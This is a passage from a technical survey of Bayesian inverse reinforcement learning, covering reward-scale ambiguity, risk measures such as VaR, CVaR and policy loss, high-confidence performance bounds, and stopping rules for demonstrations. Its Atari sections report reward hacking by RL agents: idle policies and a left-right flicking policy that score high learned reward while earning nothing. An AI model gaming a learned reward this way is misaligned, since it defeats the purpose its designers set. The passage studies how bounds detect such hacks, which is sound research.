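Finding the lower tail requires sorting returns that come from different reward functions. This only makes sense if a return of −5 under one reward function is worse than a return of −3 under another. A reward function's unit and zero point don't affect which policy is better under that function, but they can affect comparisons across functions, and the data may not determine either one.

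### An example with two rewards

Suppose the posterior contains two equally likely rewards, r₁ and r₂. Policy A returns 10 under r₁ and 0 under r₂, and policy B returns 8 under r₁ and 1 under r₂. At any α of 0.5 or more, the tail holds only the lower of a policy's two returns, so CVaR equals the worst-case return, which is 0 for A and 1 for B. B therefore ranks higher by CVaR.

Subtracting 20 from every return under r₁ doesn't change the preference within either reward, since A still beats B by 2 under r₁ and loses by 1 under r₂. But the worst cases become −10 for A and −12 for B, so A now ranks higher.

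Regret avoids this problem because it measures how far a policy falls short of the better of the two policies under the same reward. A's largest regret is 1 and B's is 2, with or without the subtraction. But regret depends on scale. Multiplying r₂ by 4 doesn't change how policies rank under r₂ either, yet it raises A's largest regret to 4, while B's stays at 2, so B is now preferred.

| Version | A | B | Worst case favours | Maximum regret favours |
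|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | (10, 0) | (8, 1) | B | A |
| r₁ minus 20 | (−10, 0) | (−12, 1) | A | A |
| r₂ times 4 | (10, 0) | (8, 4) | B | B |

An arbitrary zero point only causes trouble for methods that depend on the tail, while an arbitrary scale affects any method that averages over hypotheses. For an agent that ignores risk and maximises average return, the subtraction lowers both averages by 10 and leaves the choice unchanged. The multiplication changes the averages from 5 and 4.5 to 5 and 6, which reverses the choice.

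### What the two likelihoods identify

Under the softmax model of a demonstrator, the odds of choosing action a over action b in state s depend only on a difference:

$$\ln\frac{P(a\mid s,R)}{P(b\mid s,R)}=\beta\,\big(Q^*_R(s,a)-Q^*_R(s,b)\big).$$

In a task that never ends, adding a constant c to the reward of every step raises all the action values by c/(1−γ) and leaves the differences between them unchanged. This is potential shaping with the same potential in every state, and demonstrations cannot rule out potential shaping of any kind. Skalse and colleagues prove that demonstrations also leave open how a reward is divided among the possible next states, which has no effect on returns while the environment stays the same. Shaping shifts the expected return of every policy by the same amount, but that amount can differ between hypotheses, like the 20 in the example.

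Demonstrations identify the reward scale only relative to β, because doubling every reward and halving β cancel out. Even if β is right on average, the inferred scale reflects how consistently the demonstrator chose, which is a poor guide to how much is at stake. The inferred scale can be much the same for a dangerous task demonstrated carelessly as for a trivial task demonstrated carefully.

The Bradley–Terry model also depends only on differences between scores. When each answer from a language model is scored as a whole, adding one constant to every score leaves every preference probability unchanged (*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, 2025). *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) proves that, with enough comparisons, the estimated reward converges to the true one up to an additive constant.

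Adding a constant c to the reward at every step changes the difference in total reward between trajectories of T₁ and T₂ steps by c(T₁ − T₂). This change is zero when the lengths are equal, so only comparisons of unequal lengths contain information about c. Skalse and colleagues show that noisy comparisons of complete trajectories leave an additive constant in the returns undetermined, and that comparing fragments of every length determines it. These fragments include an empty one, whose return of zero by definition fixes the constant, but few raters ever judge whether a clip is better than no clip.

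The constant can matter a lot when episodes differ in length. On the Atari game Beam Rider, Brown and colleagues evaluated a policy that does nothing and lasts 99,994 steps, while their best ordinary policy lasts about 3,000. An extra 0.001 per step would add about 100 to the idle policy's return but only about 3 to the other's. Here the constant changes which policy is better, so rewards with different constants define different tasks, and no choice of zero point should remove that difference.

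Every sampled reward has a definite scale and zero point, so the posterior samples do not show whether the data determined them. Where the data do not, they come from the prior and the way the designer encoded the features.

### What a fixed weight norm discards

Brown and Niekum fix the scale of the reward weights because rescaling them can give a suboptimal policy any positive loss, which would make a bound on the loss meaningless. They require the weights to have an L1 norm of 1 (the absolute values sum to 1), while BROIL and Bayesian REX require an L2 norm of 1 (the squares sum to 1).

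Either choice excludes the all-zero reward, under which all outcomes are equally good. It also removes differences in the overall scale of rewards. Under one hypothesis, all outcomes may be nearly equally good, while under another a single mistake is a disaster, yet the two may differ mainly in the length of their weight vectors. Fixing the norm makes those lengths equal.

Rewards whose weights have the same norm can still produce returns on different scales. For example, recording a distance in centimetres instead of metres multiplies that feature by 100, so any given weight on it has 100 times the effect. The choice between the L1 and L2 norms also matters. Suppose a policy accumulates 10 units of each of 64 features. If a reward puts a weight of 1 on one feature, the return is 10 under either norm. If the reward spreads its weight evenly, the return is still 10 with L1, where each weight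 is 1/64, but 80 with L2, where each weight is 1/8. L2 therefore gives more influence to rewards that depend on many features.

Perhaps the most worrying effect of normalizing the weights is on hazards that the data don't cover. In a robot arm experiment by Javed and colleagues, the demonstrations never entered one region of the table, and the sampled weights for that region ranged widely between −1 and 1. Suppose the data also show that reaching the target is good, and the target gets a weight of 0.8. The unseen region's weight can then be no lower than −0.6 if the L2 norm is fixed at 1, or −0.2 if the L1 norm is. Evidence about the target thus limits how bad the unseen region can be, even though the two are unrelated. If the region is a hundred times as bad as the target is good, no hypothesis near the top of the posterior will reflect that.

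### Rewards need a reference point

Fixing the norm doesn't fix the zero point. With linear rewards, a state has zero reward if its features are all zero, and which states those are depends on the encoding. This problem arises in *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017), whose method treats a designer's reward function as evidence about what the designer wanted, then plans for the worst of the sampled hypotheses. The paper proves that adding a fixed vector to all the features in the training environment leaves the posterior unchanged, but doing so can change the worst-case plan.

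An agent that chooses between two actions by their worst-case return favors whichever action the designer sets to zero. If the designer subtracts the features of action 2 from both, action 2 returns 0 under every hypothesis, so the agent chooses it unless action 1 is better under every hypothesis. Subtracting the features of action 1 instead makes the agent favor action 1.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried three reference points. Setting the starting state's reward to zero makes the agent stay where it is when it is very unsure. Subtracting the average features from the training environment makes it fall back on familiar behaviour. Subtracting a quantity that works like a softened maximum of the returns available under each hypothesis is close to measuring regret. The training features did best in a preliminary comparison. The researchers suspect this is because their test environments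 resembled the training ones, and they expect the right choice to depend on the situation.

Later work on preferences reached a similar conclusion through different reasoning. *Provable Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2023) chooses a policy for the least favourable reward in a confidence set, and subtracts the return of a reference policy before looking for that reward. It subtracts this return because the set can measure uncertainty about the difference in reward between two trajectories, but not about the reward of a single trajectory. *In-Dataset Trajectory Return Regularization for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2024) uses the same correction for the same reason.

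One can also build the reference into the reward itself. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) requires the average reward under a reference policy μ to equal a chosen number g(s) in each state s. In medicine, μ could be standard care and g(s) its average recorded outcome. *Scalable Multi-Task Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that, once μ and g are given, the demonstrator's policy determines a unique reward. However, a different μ or g would give a different reward. If g is zero everywhere, μ has an expected return of zero under every hypothesis, so any other policy's return is its advantage over μ.

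### Four performance measures

Here ρ\*(r) is the highest expected return any policy can achieve under r, π_E is the demonstrator's policy, and π_rand is a policy that chooses actions uniformly at random.

| Measure | Formula | Unaffected by | Extra work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute return | $\rho(\pi,r)$ | Neither zero point nor scale | None |
| Return relative to the demonstrator | $\rho(\pi,r)-\rho(\pi_E,r)$ | Zero point | Estimate the demonstrator's return |
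| Policy loss | $\rho^*(r)-\rho(\pi,r)$ | Zero point | Find an optimal policy for every sampled reward |
| Normalised loss | $\dfrac{\rho^*(r)-\rho(\pi,r)}{\rho^*(r)-\rho(\pi_{\mathrm{rand}},r)}$ | Zero point and scale | As for policy loss, plus evaluate the random policy |

For the two losses, high values are bad, so the tail consists of the largest ones.

Absolute return is the right measure when reward values mean the same thing under every hypothesis, as with repair costs in dollars. A hypothesis under which every policy is expensive then belongs in the tail. When rewards are learned from choices alone, a hypothesis that gives every policy a low return may be in the tail only because of where its zero point was set.

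The demonstrator-relative measure takes little computation for linear rewards. Brown and colleagues average the discounted feature totals of the demonstrations, subtract that average from the policy's feature counts, and multiply the difference by each sampled weight vector. The average can be a poor estimate of the demonstrator's feature counts when there are only a few demonstrations. The zero point cancels only if the demonstrations and the policy start from the same distribution of states, since potential shaping shifts a return by an amount that depends on the starting state. Outperforming a weak demonstrator also guarantees little about how good the policy is.

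Policy loss doesn't depend on how well the demonstrator did. Brown and Niekum prefer it because it works with partial and noisy demonstrations, and because it covers every possible starting state, including those with no demonstration. The amount of computation it needs depends on how the posterior was obtained. Bayesian IRL already computes the optimal values for each sampled reward, so calculating the loss takes little extra work. Bayesian REX doesn't compute these values. On Atari, finding them would take ten hours or more of training per reward, so a thousand sampled rewards would need more than a year of GPU time.

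*Autonomous Assessment of Demonstration Sufficiency via Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Trinh, Chen and Brown, 2024) introduced normalised loss to set a threshold for when a robot has seen enough demonstrations, because a threshold in raw reward units is impossible to interpret. A normalised loss of 0 means optimal and 1 means no better than acting at random, so a user can ask for a loss of at most, say, 10%. The paper also proposes measuring the percentage improvement over a baseline, such as a policy known to be safe but not very good.

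A drawback of removing scale is that trivial hypotheses count as much as catastrophic ones. Suppose that under one reward the best policy returns 0, the random policy −1,000 and the robot's policy −100, so the normalised loss is 0.1. Under another reward the three returns are 1, 0.9 and 0.95, so the normalised loss is 0.5. The second hypothesis will enter the tail before the first, although the robot loses 100 under the first and 0.05 under the second. If the random policy is almost optimal under some hypothesis, the denominator is close to zero and the ratio may be very large.

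Normalising also makes the ranking of policies depend on the random policy's return, even though nobody intends to use that policy. In the example with policies A and B, if the random policy returns 0 under r₁ and −1 under r₂, the largest normalised loss is 0.5 for A and 0.2 for B, so B ranks higher. If it returns 7 under r₁ instead, B's largest loss rises to 0.67 and A ranks higher.

### A grid with one ambiguous demonstration

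An experiment with BROIL shows how much the choice of measure can change behaviour. Brown and colleagues built a small grid of white and red cells with unknown costs and an exit in the bottom right corner. The agent sees one demonstration, which stays on white cells on its way to the exit. The demonstration doesn't cover the top right, where the shortest route to the exit goes through red. Brown and colleagues sampled 2,000 rewards by Bayesian IRL with β = 10 and weights of L2 norm 1, then optimised CVaR at α = 0.95 with a discount factor of 0.95.

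The policy optimised for absolute return takes a shortcut through a red cell at the far right. The policy optimised for return relative to the demonstrator avoids red cells, and takes shortcuts only when the objective also gives enough weight to average performance.

This happens because the two measures put different hypotheses in the tail. The demonstrator headed for the exit, so white cells probably carry a penalty too. For absolute return, the worst hypotheses are those in which white has a large penalty and red only a slightly larger one, so the best protection is a short route. But the demonstrator also crossed white cells, so subtracting the demonstrator's return removes much of that penalty. The worst hypotheses are then those in which red is much worse than white, because the demonstrator never entered a red cell.

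In a simplified version without discounting, the shortcut crosses two white cells and one red, the detour crosses five white cells, and the demonstration crossed six. Under hypothesis H₁, white and red cells both have a reward of −0.7. Under H₂, white cells have a reward of −0.1 and red cells about −1.

| Measure | Shortcut, H₁ | Shortcut, H₂ | Detour, H₁ | Detour, H₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute return | −2.1 | −1.2 | −3.5 | −0.5 |
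| Relative to the demonstrator | 2.1 | −0.6 | 0.7 | 0.1 |
| Policy loss | 0 | 0.7 | 1.4 | 0 |

The shortcut has the better worst-case absolute return, at −2.1 compared with −3.5 for the detour, but the detour has the better worst case relative to the demonstrator, at 0.1 compared with −0.6. The relative measure appears safer here partly because of where the demonstration happened to start. If the demonstration had started closer to the exit and crossed only three white cells, the relative worst cases would be −0.9 for the shortcut and −1.4 for the detour, and the shortcut would rank higher on both measures. Policy loss compares the routes from the same starting point and ranks the shortcut higher whatever the length of the demonstration.

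The absolute policy in the original grid also differs from the demonstration in one state. A reviewer of the paper by Brown and colleagues suspected that the planner was indifferent between two actions in that state. The published version explains instead that at β = 10 the posterior includes rewards under which the demonstrator made a mistake, and that with a much larger β the policy copies every demonstrated action.

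Brown and colleagues deliberately didn't choose a true reward for this grid, so the experiment can't show which policy is better. As expected, each policy did better in the tail of the measure it was optimised for.

### Choosing a measure

Absolute return is the right measure when the rewards share a real unit and a meaningful zero. When the rewards are inferred from choices alone, policy loss is the first choice, provided that planning for each sampled reward is computationally feasible. If it isn't, or if the practical question is whether to replace a competent driver or an existing controller, the better measure is return relative to that baseline, with both run from the same starting states. Normalised loss is best kept for thresholds that people have to read, with the raw loss reported beside it. Any hypothesis under which the random policy is nearly optimal needs a separate look.

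For any measure, it is worth repeating the calculation with the other weight norm, and with a constant added to all the returns under a few of the hypotheses. If the ranking of the policies changes, it depends on a convention that the data do not determine, and any report of the result should include that convention.

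## Bounding the performance of a given policy

Once the sampled rewards share a scale and a reference point, one can use them to calculate how badly a particular policy might do. The calculation requires only the policy's score under each reward hypothesis, so the policy can come from any source, such as the same demonstrations, an engineer's hand-tuning, or training on a different task.

### The evaluation problem

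Brown and colleagues state the problem for a policy π, a set of demonstrations D and a performance statistic g(π, R), such as expected return. The true reward R\* is unknown. The task is to compute a number ĝ from π and D such that

$$\Pr\big(g(\pi,R^*)\ge \hat g(\pi,D)\big)\ge 1-\delta.$$

With δ = 0.05, the policy's performance is at least ĝ with 95% probability. If g is a loss, the inequality reverses and ĝ is an upper bound. The probability comes from the reward posterior, so the guarantee assumes that the posterior is correct (a later section covers the case where it isn't). Under that assumption, the highest ĝ that meets the condition is the policy's VaR at α = 1−δ.

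Brown and Niekum had earlier posed a slightly different problem, which involves two probabilities. The tail level α sets how far into the posterior's tail to look. A separate confidence level, usually 95%, accounts for the error in estimating the edge of the tail from a finite number of samples. The two are easy to confuse because both are often 0.95, but more sampling reduces only the estimation error.

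### From sampled weights to a bound

For linear rewards the calculation is short:

1. Run the policy many times and average the feature totals, which gives its feature counts Φ.
2. Put the N sampled weight vectors into a matrix W, one per row, and compute WΦ. Each entry is the policy's expected return under one hypothesis.
3. Sort the entries.
4. Read off the value that has a share 1−α of the entries below it.

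Suppose a policy accumulates 5 units of one feature and 2 of another. Its return is 4 − 1.2 = 2.8 under the reward weights (0.8, −0.6) and 3 − 1.6 = 1.4 under (0.6, −0.8). Neither calculation requires running the policy again. Evaluating a policy exactly in an environment with |S| states takes on the order of |S|³ operations, so evaluating it separately under N reward hypotheses would take N|S|³. Computing the feature counts once and reusing them takes |S|³ + Nk for k features. For 10,000 hypotheses and 64 features, Nk is 640,000 multiplications.

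For a bound on policy loss, one subtracts each entry from the best achievable return under that hypothesis before sorting.

The feature counts are estimates. In the Atari experiments, Brown and colleagues averaged 100 runs per policy, so the estimated return under any one hypothesis has a standard error of a tenth of the standard deviation across runs. Drawing more posterior samples doesn't reduce this error, and the quantile doesn't include it.

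### An allowance for finite sampling

A quantile from a finite sample can land on the wrong side of the true one. Brown and Niekum correct for this with an argument that works for any continuous distribution of losses. Let ν be the true VaR of the loss, and take N independent samples from the posterior. Each sample's loss falls below ν with probability α, so the number that do so follows a binomial distribution, like the number of heads in N tosses of a biased coin. Now sort the losses and call the j-th smallest Z_j. It lies above ν exactly when at most j−1 of the samples fall below ν, so

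$$P(\nu<Z_j)=\sum_{i=0}^{j-1}\binom{N}{i}\alpha^i(1-\alpha)^{N-i}.$$

The bound is Z_j for the smallest j that brings this sum up to 95%.

With 1,000 samples and α = 0.95, about 950 losses should fall below ν, with a standard deviation of about 7. The 950th smallest loss would therefore be below ν about half the time. The 962nd is the first that is at least ν with 95% probability. For returns, the corresponding bound is the 39th lowest sample, whereas the plain quantile would be about the 50th.

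Brown and Niekum's own formula gives the 961st. They replace the binomial with a normal distribution and use

$$k=\Big\lceil N\alpha+1.645\sqrt{N\alpha(1-\alpha)}-\tfrac12\Big\rceil,$$

which comes to 950 + 11.3 − 0.5, rounded up. The source of the discrepancy is that their sum runs to j instead of j−1, so it counts a case in which Z_j is itself below ν. Changing the −½ to +½ corrects it. Trinh and colleagues later derived the sum with the right limit, but the algorithm in their appendix still uses the old formula.

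This hardly matters with 1,000 samples, since the 961st loss gives about 94% confidence and the 962nd about 96%. It matters more with few samples. Given 30 samples, the formula returns the largest loss as a 95% bound, but the actual confidence is 1 − 0.95³⁰, or about 79%.

That calculation also gives the smallest sample for which some entry in the sorted list is a valid bound. The largest of N independent losses exceeds ν with probability 1 − α^N, so 95% confidence requires α^N to be at most 0.05. This means at least 59 samples at α = 0.95 and 299 at α = 0.99.

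These counts assume independent samples, but successive draws from a Markov chain are correlated. If each draw has a correlation of 0.8 with the one before, and the correlation decays geometrically, 1,000 draws are equivalent to only about 110 independent ones. Brown and Niekum ran their grid experiments for 10,000 steps, discarded the first 100 and kept every twentieth, which leaves 495 samples. Even if all 495 are independent, the bound at α = 0.99 is the second-largest loss among them.

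Bayesian REX has no such margin, because Brown and colleagues use the 5% quantile of their 9,750 samples directly. The chain's step size suggests that these samples may be equivalent to 300 independent ones. If so, the bound from the binomial sum would be the 9th lowest of 300 values rather than the 15th, which corresponds to using the 3% quantile of the full list instead of the 5% quantile.

The sorted list also gives an estimate of CVaR, but the binomial argument doesn't guarantee its accuracy. The argument only counts how many samples fall below a level, while CVaR depends on how large the rare losses are, and a hypothesis that wasn't sampled could have an arbitrarily large loss. A comparable guarantee for CVaR requires a known limit on the worst possible loss. This may be one reason the experiments below all report VaR.

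### What one can guarantee without a posterior

Older bounds don't use a prior. Brown and Niekum use a simple bound of this kind, the worst-case feature bound, as their baseline. It compares the policy's feature counts with the demonstrator's and finds the reward weights, with absolute values summing to 1, that maximize the policy's loss relative to the demonstrator. These weights are zero except on the feature with the largest gap, so the bound equals that gap. It holds if the demonstrator is optimal and the demonstrations give an accurate estimate of the demonstrator's feature counts.

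Abbeel and Ng (2004) and Syed and Schapire (2008) addressed the second condition using Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far an average of m independent observations is likely to stray from the true mean. They used it to calculate how many demonstrations would guarantee a loss no greater than a given level. The guarantee covers every reward whose weights satisfy the norm limit, including rewards that the demonstrator's behavior makes implausible.

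Much better bounds are hard to obtain without further assumptions. *How does Inverse RL Scale to Large State Spaces?* (2024) points out that expert demonstrations carry no information about how other policies perform under the true reward. A learned policy's performance is guaranteed only if it visits nearly the same states as the expert. The Bayesian bound is more informative because it assumes a prior and a softmax model, under which an action the demonstrator passed over was probably worse than the one taken.

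Work on guarantees without a prior has continued. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) constructs ellipsoidal confidence sets for the parameters of the expert's reward and collects fresh demonstrations in each round. For a linear reward, such a set leads directly to a lower bound. If the ellipsoid has centre ŵ, radius c and an invertible matrix H that measures how much the data reveal in each direction, the lowest return inside it is

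$$\hat w^\top\Phi-c\sqrt{\Phi^\top H^{-1}\Phi}.$$

The penalty grows when the policy accumulates features that the demonstrations give little information about. If the demonstrations give no information about some direction of the weights, H has no inverse and the bound is infinitely loose, unless something else limits the weights. A Bayesian posterior never has this problem, because the prior limits the weights in that direction.

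### Random grids and a driving simulator

Brown and Niekum tested their bound on 200 random 9×9 grids. Each cell has one of eight terrain types, with random weights whose absolute values sum to 1. Moves go in the intended direction 70% of the time, the discount factor is 0.9, and the agent may start from any of nine cells. The demonstrations are optimal, so β is high, at 100. They compared their bound with Syed and Schapire's on policies from Abbeel and Ng's projection algorithm, to which both bounds apply. The table gives the average upper bound on policy loss and the share of cases where the true loss was below the bound.

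| Bound | 1 demonstration | 5 | 9 | Held in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VaR, α = 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.25 | 0.13 | 98% |
| VaR, α = 0.99 | 1.14 | 0.29 | 0.15 | 100% |
| Syed and Schapire | 142.59 | 63.77 | 47.53 | 100% |

Brown and Niekum calculate that Syed and Schapire's bound would need 23,146 demonstrations to get down to the 0.94 that theirs reaches with one. The comparison is a little unfair, because the older bound is empty at this scale. No two cells can differ in reward by more than 1, so with a discount factor of 0.9 no policy can lose more than 10. A bound of 142.59 rules out nothing, and the number only falls below 10 after some 200 demonstrations. (The formula in the paper's appendix gives about 102 for one demonstration, not 142.59, which would roughly halve the 23,146 but leave the conclusion standing.)

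The worst-case feature bound is a stronger baseline. It always held in the same kind of grid, but the VaR bounds were often about four times tighter. Brown and Niekum also tested the VaR bounds on bad policies, which they made by taking the optimal policy and switching a chosen number of states to a wrong action. After nine demonstrations, the bounds still held more than 95% of the time for a policy that was wrong in 64 of the 81 cells. After one demonstration, they held less often as the policy got worse, except at α = 0.99.

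These results are for a favourable case, in which the true weights came from the uniform distribution used as the prior and the demonstrator made no mistakes. When the demonstrator made mistakes and β was too high, the bound was often below the true loss.

The second test is closer to how someone might use the bound. In a driving simulator, a car moves faster than the traffic on a three-lane road and has to change lanes to avoid collisions. The reward features are the lane (including off-road on either side) and whether the car is in a collision. The task was to rank three policies given one 100-step demonstration with random lane changes but no collisions. One policy drives safely and prefers the right lane, one stays on the road but ignores other cars, and one stays on the road and tries to hit them. The bounds are averages over 20 repetitions.

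| Policy | Collisions | Worst-case feature bound | VaR bound, α = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe, prefers right lane | 0 | 5.51 | 0.85 |
| Ignores other cars | 13.65 | 1.93 | 1.09 |
| Tries to hit cars | 42.75 | 4.11 | 2.44 |

The worst-case bound ranks the safe driver last, behind the one trying to cause crashes, because the safe driver's lane use differs so much from the demonstrator's. Each policy has 10 units of discounted time to spread over the lanes. The demonstrator divides it fairly evenly, so a car that always keeps to the right differs from the demonstrator by up to 6.7 units on that one feature. Collisions take up much less time, so they produce smaller gaps. The worst-case reward for the safe driver heavily penalises the right lane, although the demonstrator drove there freely.

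The VaR bound gives such rewards little weight, because the demonstrator's choices would have been poor under them. It ranks all three policies correctly. However, the bound is 0.85 for the policy with no collisions and 1.09 for the one with nearly 14, which is not a large gap for such a difference in collisions.

### Atari policies that do nothing

Bayesian REX made it possible to compute these bounds for games played from pixels. Brown and colleagues trained an agent on the true score of Beam Rider, a shooting game, and saved it at four stages, from A (worst) to D (best). They added a policy that does nothing and survives until the emulator stops the episode. The predicted returns are in the units of the learned rewards. Only the last two columns use information from the game.

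| Policy | Predicted mean | Lower bound, α = 0.95 | True score | Steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 17.1 | 7.9 | 481 | 1,373 |
| B | 22.7 | 11.9 | 703 | 1,413 |
| C | 45.5 | 24.9 | 1,829 | 2,390 |
| D | 57.6 | 31.5 | 2,587 | 2,965 |
| Does nothing | 102.5 | −1,557.1 | 0 | 99,994 |

The predicted mean and the lower bound both rank policies A to D correctly. The idle policy has the highest mean of the five but by far the lowest bound. An agent that maximised the predicted mean return would therefore favour a policy that scores nothing. This is reward hacking, in which a policy earns a high learned reward without doing what the reward was supposed to measure.

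The −1,557.1 is a small per-step loss added up over 100,000 steps. An idle step is worth about +0.001 on average over the posterior, but about −0.016 at the edge of the worst 5%. The bound shows that the policy is risky because some hypotheses in the posterior penalise idling.

On Seaquest, a submarine game, too few of the sampled reward functions penalize idling. The idle policy again survives to the end and scores 0, yet its lower bound is 842.5, while the best trained policy has a bound of 25.3 and a score of 888. Even at the edge of the tail, an idle step is worth about +0.008. The trained policy gets more per step, but the idle policy lasts 44 times as long. When Brown and colleagues added one ranked recording of 3,000 idle steps and reran the inference, the idle policy's bound fell to −578.2, below all the others.

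The idle policy also gets the lowest bound on Enduro, a driving game, and on Space Invaders, where idling doesn't prolong the episode. Breakout is more complicated, and a later section returns to it. A good lower bound for a very long episode therefore deserves little trust until the data include at least one comparison involving a similar episode.

Another test fixed the length by using only the first 2,000 steps of three Beam Rider policies. One was trained on the true score, and another maximised the MAP reward from Bayesian REX. The third, a reward hack that an earlier version of the method had produced, flicks the ship left and right to stay between the enemies' lines of fire.

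| Policy | Lower bound, α = 0.95 | True score |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on the true score | 19.5 | 2,135 |
| Trained on the Bayesian REX reward | 38.1 | 649 |
| Flicks left and right | 10.2 | 2 |

The bound identifies the hack, but it ranks the Bayesian REX policy well above one with more than three times the score. The Bayesian REX policy was trained to do well under a reward from the same posterior that is then used to assess it, so any mistake that most of the hypotheses share will inflate its estimated performance. Using the lower tail doesn't protect against this. A check against preference comparisons that were not used in the inference would be more convincing.

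### Recordings of human play

Brown and colleagues also tested the bounds on recordings in which one of them played in deliberately odd ways. Here the feature totals come from a single recording rather than an average over several. In Beam Rider, the player recorded 1,000 steps in each of four styles. The adversarial style, which moves and shoots but avoids hitting anything, is meant to score misleadingly well under a reward function that responds to busy-looking play.

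| Beam Rider recording | Predicted mean | Lower bound, α = 0.95 | True score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 12.4 | 5.8 | 1,092 |
| Bad | 10.7 | 4.5 | 396 |
| Adversarial | 8.4 | 2.4 | 176 |
| Seeks out enemy fire | 6.6 | 0.8 | 0 |

The bounds rank all the recordings correctly, so the learned reward seems to respond to destroying enemies. In Enduro, the bounds likewise rank good driving first (−113.2), then alternately passing cars and falling back (−130.4), then keeping level with the last car (−160.6), and ramming other cars last (−214.3). All four bounds are negative, although the good driver scored 177 points, so only their order is informative here. The mean gives the same ranking as the bound in both games.

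The results for Space Invaders are less encouraging because, as with the idle policies, the bounds reflected survival time rather than skill. A player who hid behind a shelter and never shot scored 0 but lasted 938 steps, and received a bound of 39.0. One who shot only at the second and fourth columns of aliens scored 315 in 728 steps and received a bound of 25.9. When Brown and colleagues cut every recording to its first 600 steps, the three best players ranked highest and the hiding player ranked fourth.

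### Knowing when to stop asking for demonstrations

A robot can also use a bound on policy loss to decide whether it has seen enough demonstrations. *Risk-Aware Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Brown, Cui and Niekum, 2019) introduced this use along with ActiveVaR, a method for choosing which state to ask about. ActiveVaR computes the VaR of the policy loss separately for each starting state, asks the demonstrator what to do in the state where it is highest, and updates the posterior. It stops once the highest value is below a threshold.

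In one of their tests, a robot learns where to put a vase or a spoon on a cluttered table, and its loss is the distance between its chosen spot and the best spot under the true reward. Because the loss is a distance, a person can set the threshold directly in centimetres. Over 100 simulated trials, the bound at α = 0.95 stayed above the actual worst error on average, and it tightened as the robot received more demonstrations.

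Most tasks have no such unit, which is why Trinh and colleagues use normalised loss (1 is as bad as acting at random). Their rule is to stop when

$$\mathrm{VaR}_\alpha\big[\text{normalised loss of the robot's policy}\big]\le\varepsilon.$$

After each demonstration, the robot samples a new posterior, finds the optimal policy for the MAP reward, computes that policy's normalised loss under every sample, and compares the bound with ε. The experiments used values of ε from 0.1 to 0.5 with α = 0.95, and compared this method with two simpler stopping rules borrowed from supervised learning. One stops when the MAP policy has stayed the same for several demonstrations in a row. The other sets aside every few demonstrations as a test set and stops when the policy reproduces all the actions in it.

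The test environments were a gridworld, a driving task, a lunar lander and a task of steering round a lava pit. Trinh and colleagues score each rule by its F1,

$$F_1=\frac{TP}{TP+\frac12(FP+FN)},$$

where TP counts correct decisions to stop, FP counts stops when the true loss was still above the threshold, and FN counts failures to stop when it was already below. In the gridworld and the driving task, the bound achieved an F1 near 1.00 at every threshold.

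The unchanged-policy rule was much less accurate. A policy can stay the same simply because successive demonstrations repeat each other. The rule with a test set was about as accurate as the bound, with no significant difference in F1, but it used at least 25% more of the available states in the gridworld and driving tasks, and far more demonstrations in the two continuous tasks. It needs more because it sets some demonstrations aside for testing and requires the policy to match the demonstrator's exact action, even when another may be just as good. By comparison, Syed and Schapire's bound would need 146,166 demonstrations for even the loosest threshold, 0.5.

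Letting the robot choose the states, as ActiveVaR does, cut the number it needed by another 13%. When the rule used percentage improvement over a baseline instead of loss, F1 was between 0.95 and 1.00. As printed, the formula divides the improvement by the baseline's return, which gives the wrong sign if that return is negative. For example, an improvement from −10 to −5 counts as a 50% decline.

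In a user study, eleven people each taught a robot in the gridworld and the driving task under all three rules, without knowing which rule was in use. The threshold was 0.3. Afterwards they rated how well the learned policy matched what they had wanted, on a scale from 1 to 5.

| | Loss bound | Unchanged policy | Test set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid: share of states shown | 22% | 45% | 64% |
| Grid: rating | 4.31 | 3.47 | 4.00 |
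| Driving: share of states shown | 25% | 69% | 60% |
| Driving: rating | 4.15 | 3.00 | 4.00 |

The savings in demonstrations are statistically significant, but the differences in rating are not, which is unsurprising with eleven participants. The bound also needed over 60% fewer demonstrations from people than from the simulated teacher. Trinh and colleagues suspect that this is because people pick informative states to demonstrate, while the simulated teacher picked states at random. The reduction occurred even though participants made mistakes in 14% of their grid demonstrations and 8% of their driving demonstrations.

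Checking the bound after every demonstration can make the robot stop too early, because a test repeated until it passes will pass too often. Repeated checking doesn't invalidate a correct posterior, which already accounts for all the data so far, but it does weaken the allowance for finite sampling. That allowance leaves up to a 5% chance at each check that the estimated VaR is too low, and the robot stops at the first low estimate. An easy precaution is to run a fresh, longer chain before accepting the decision to stop.

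The same idea works for constraints as well as rewards. *Confidence Aware Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Subramanian, Liu et al., 2024) infers from demonstrations which constraints an expert was following. The user chooses a confidence level, and the method returns a constraint that is, with that confidence, at least as strict as the true one. If there are too few demonstrations for this, it reports that more are needed.

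### PAC apprenticeship learning

None of these stopping rules comes with a proof that the robot will eventually stop. *PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bajgar, Gould and colleagues, 2025) provides one. The paper defines a policy as (ε, δ)-probably approximately correct (PAC) if its expected return is within ε of the optimum with posterior probability at least 1−δ. This is equivalent to requiring that the VaR of policy loss at α = 1−δ be at most ε, so it is Trinh and colleagues' rule with raw loss instead of normalised loss.

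Their method differs from ActiveVaR in how it picks the next question. A policy can have a high loss from a state because of a mistake it makes much later, in which case asking about that state is a poor use of the expert's time. Bajgar and colleagues illustrate this with two states. In the first, one action earns 2 and the other −2, and both lead to the second state. There, one action earns 10 and the other −10, and the task ends. Suppose the learner knows these amounts but not which action earns which, and picks at random.

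With a discount factor of 0.9, the loss is 2 + 0.9 × 10 = 11 from the first state and 10 from the second. ActiveVaR queries the first state. If the answer reveals the better action there, the average loss over the two starting states falls from 10.5 to 9.5, whereas learning the better action in the second state would have reduced it to 1.

The remedy is to measure immediate regret, which is the loss from taking the policy's action once and acting optimally from then on:

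$$V^*_r(s)-Q^*_r(s,\pi(s)).$$

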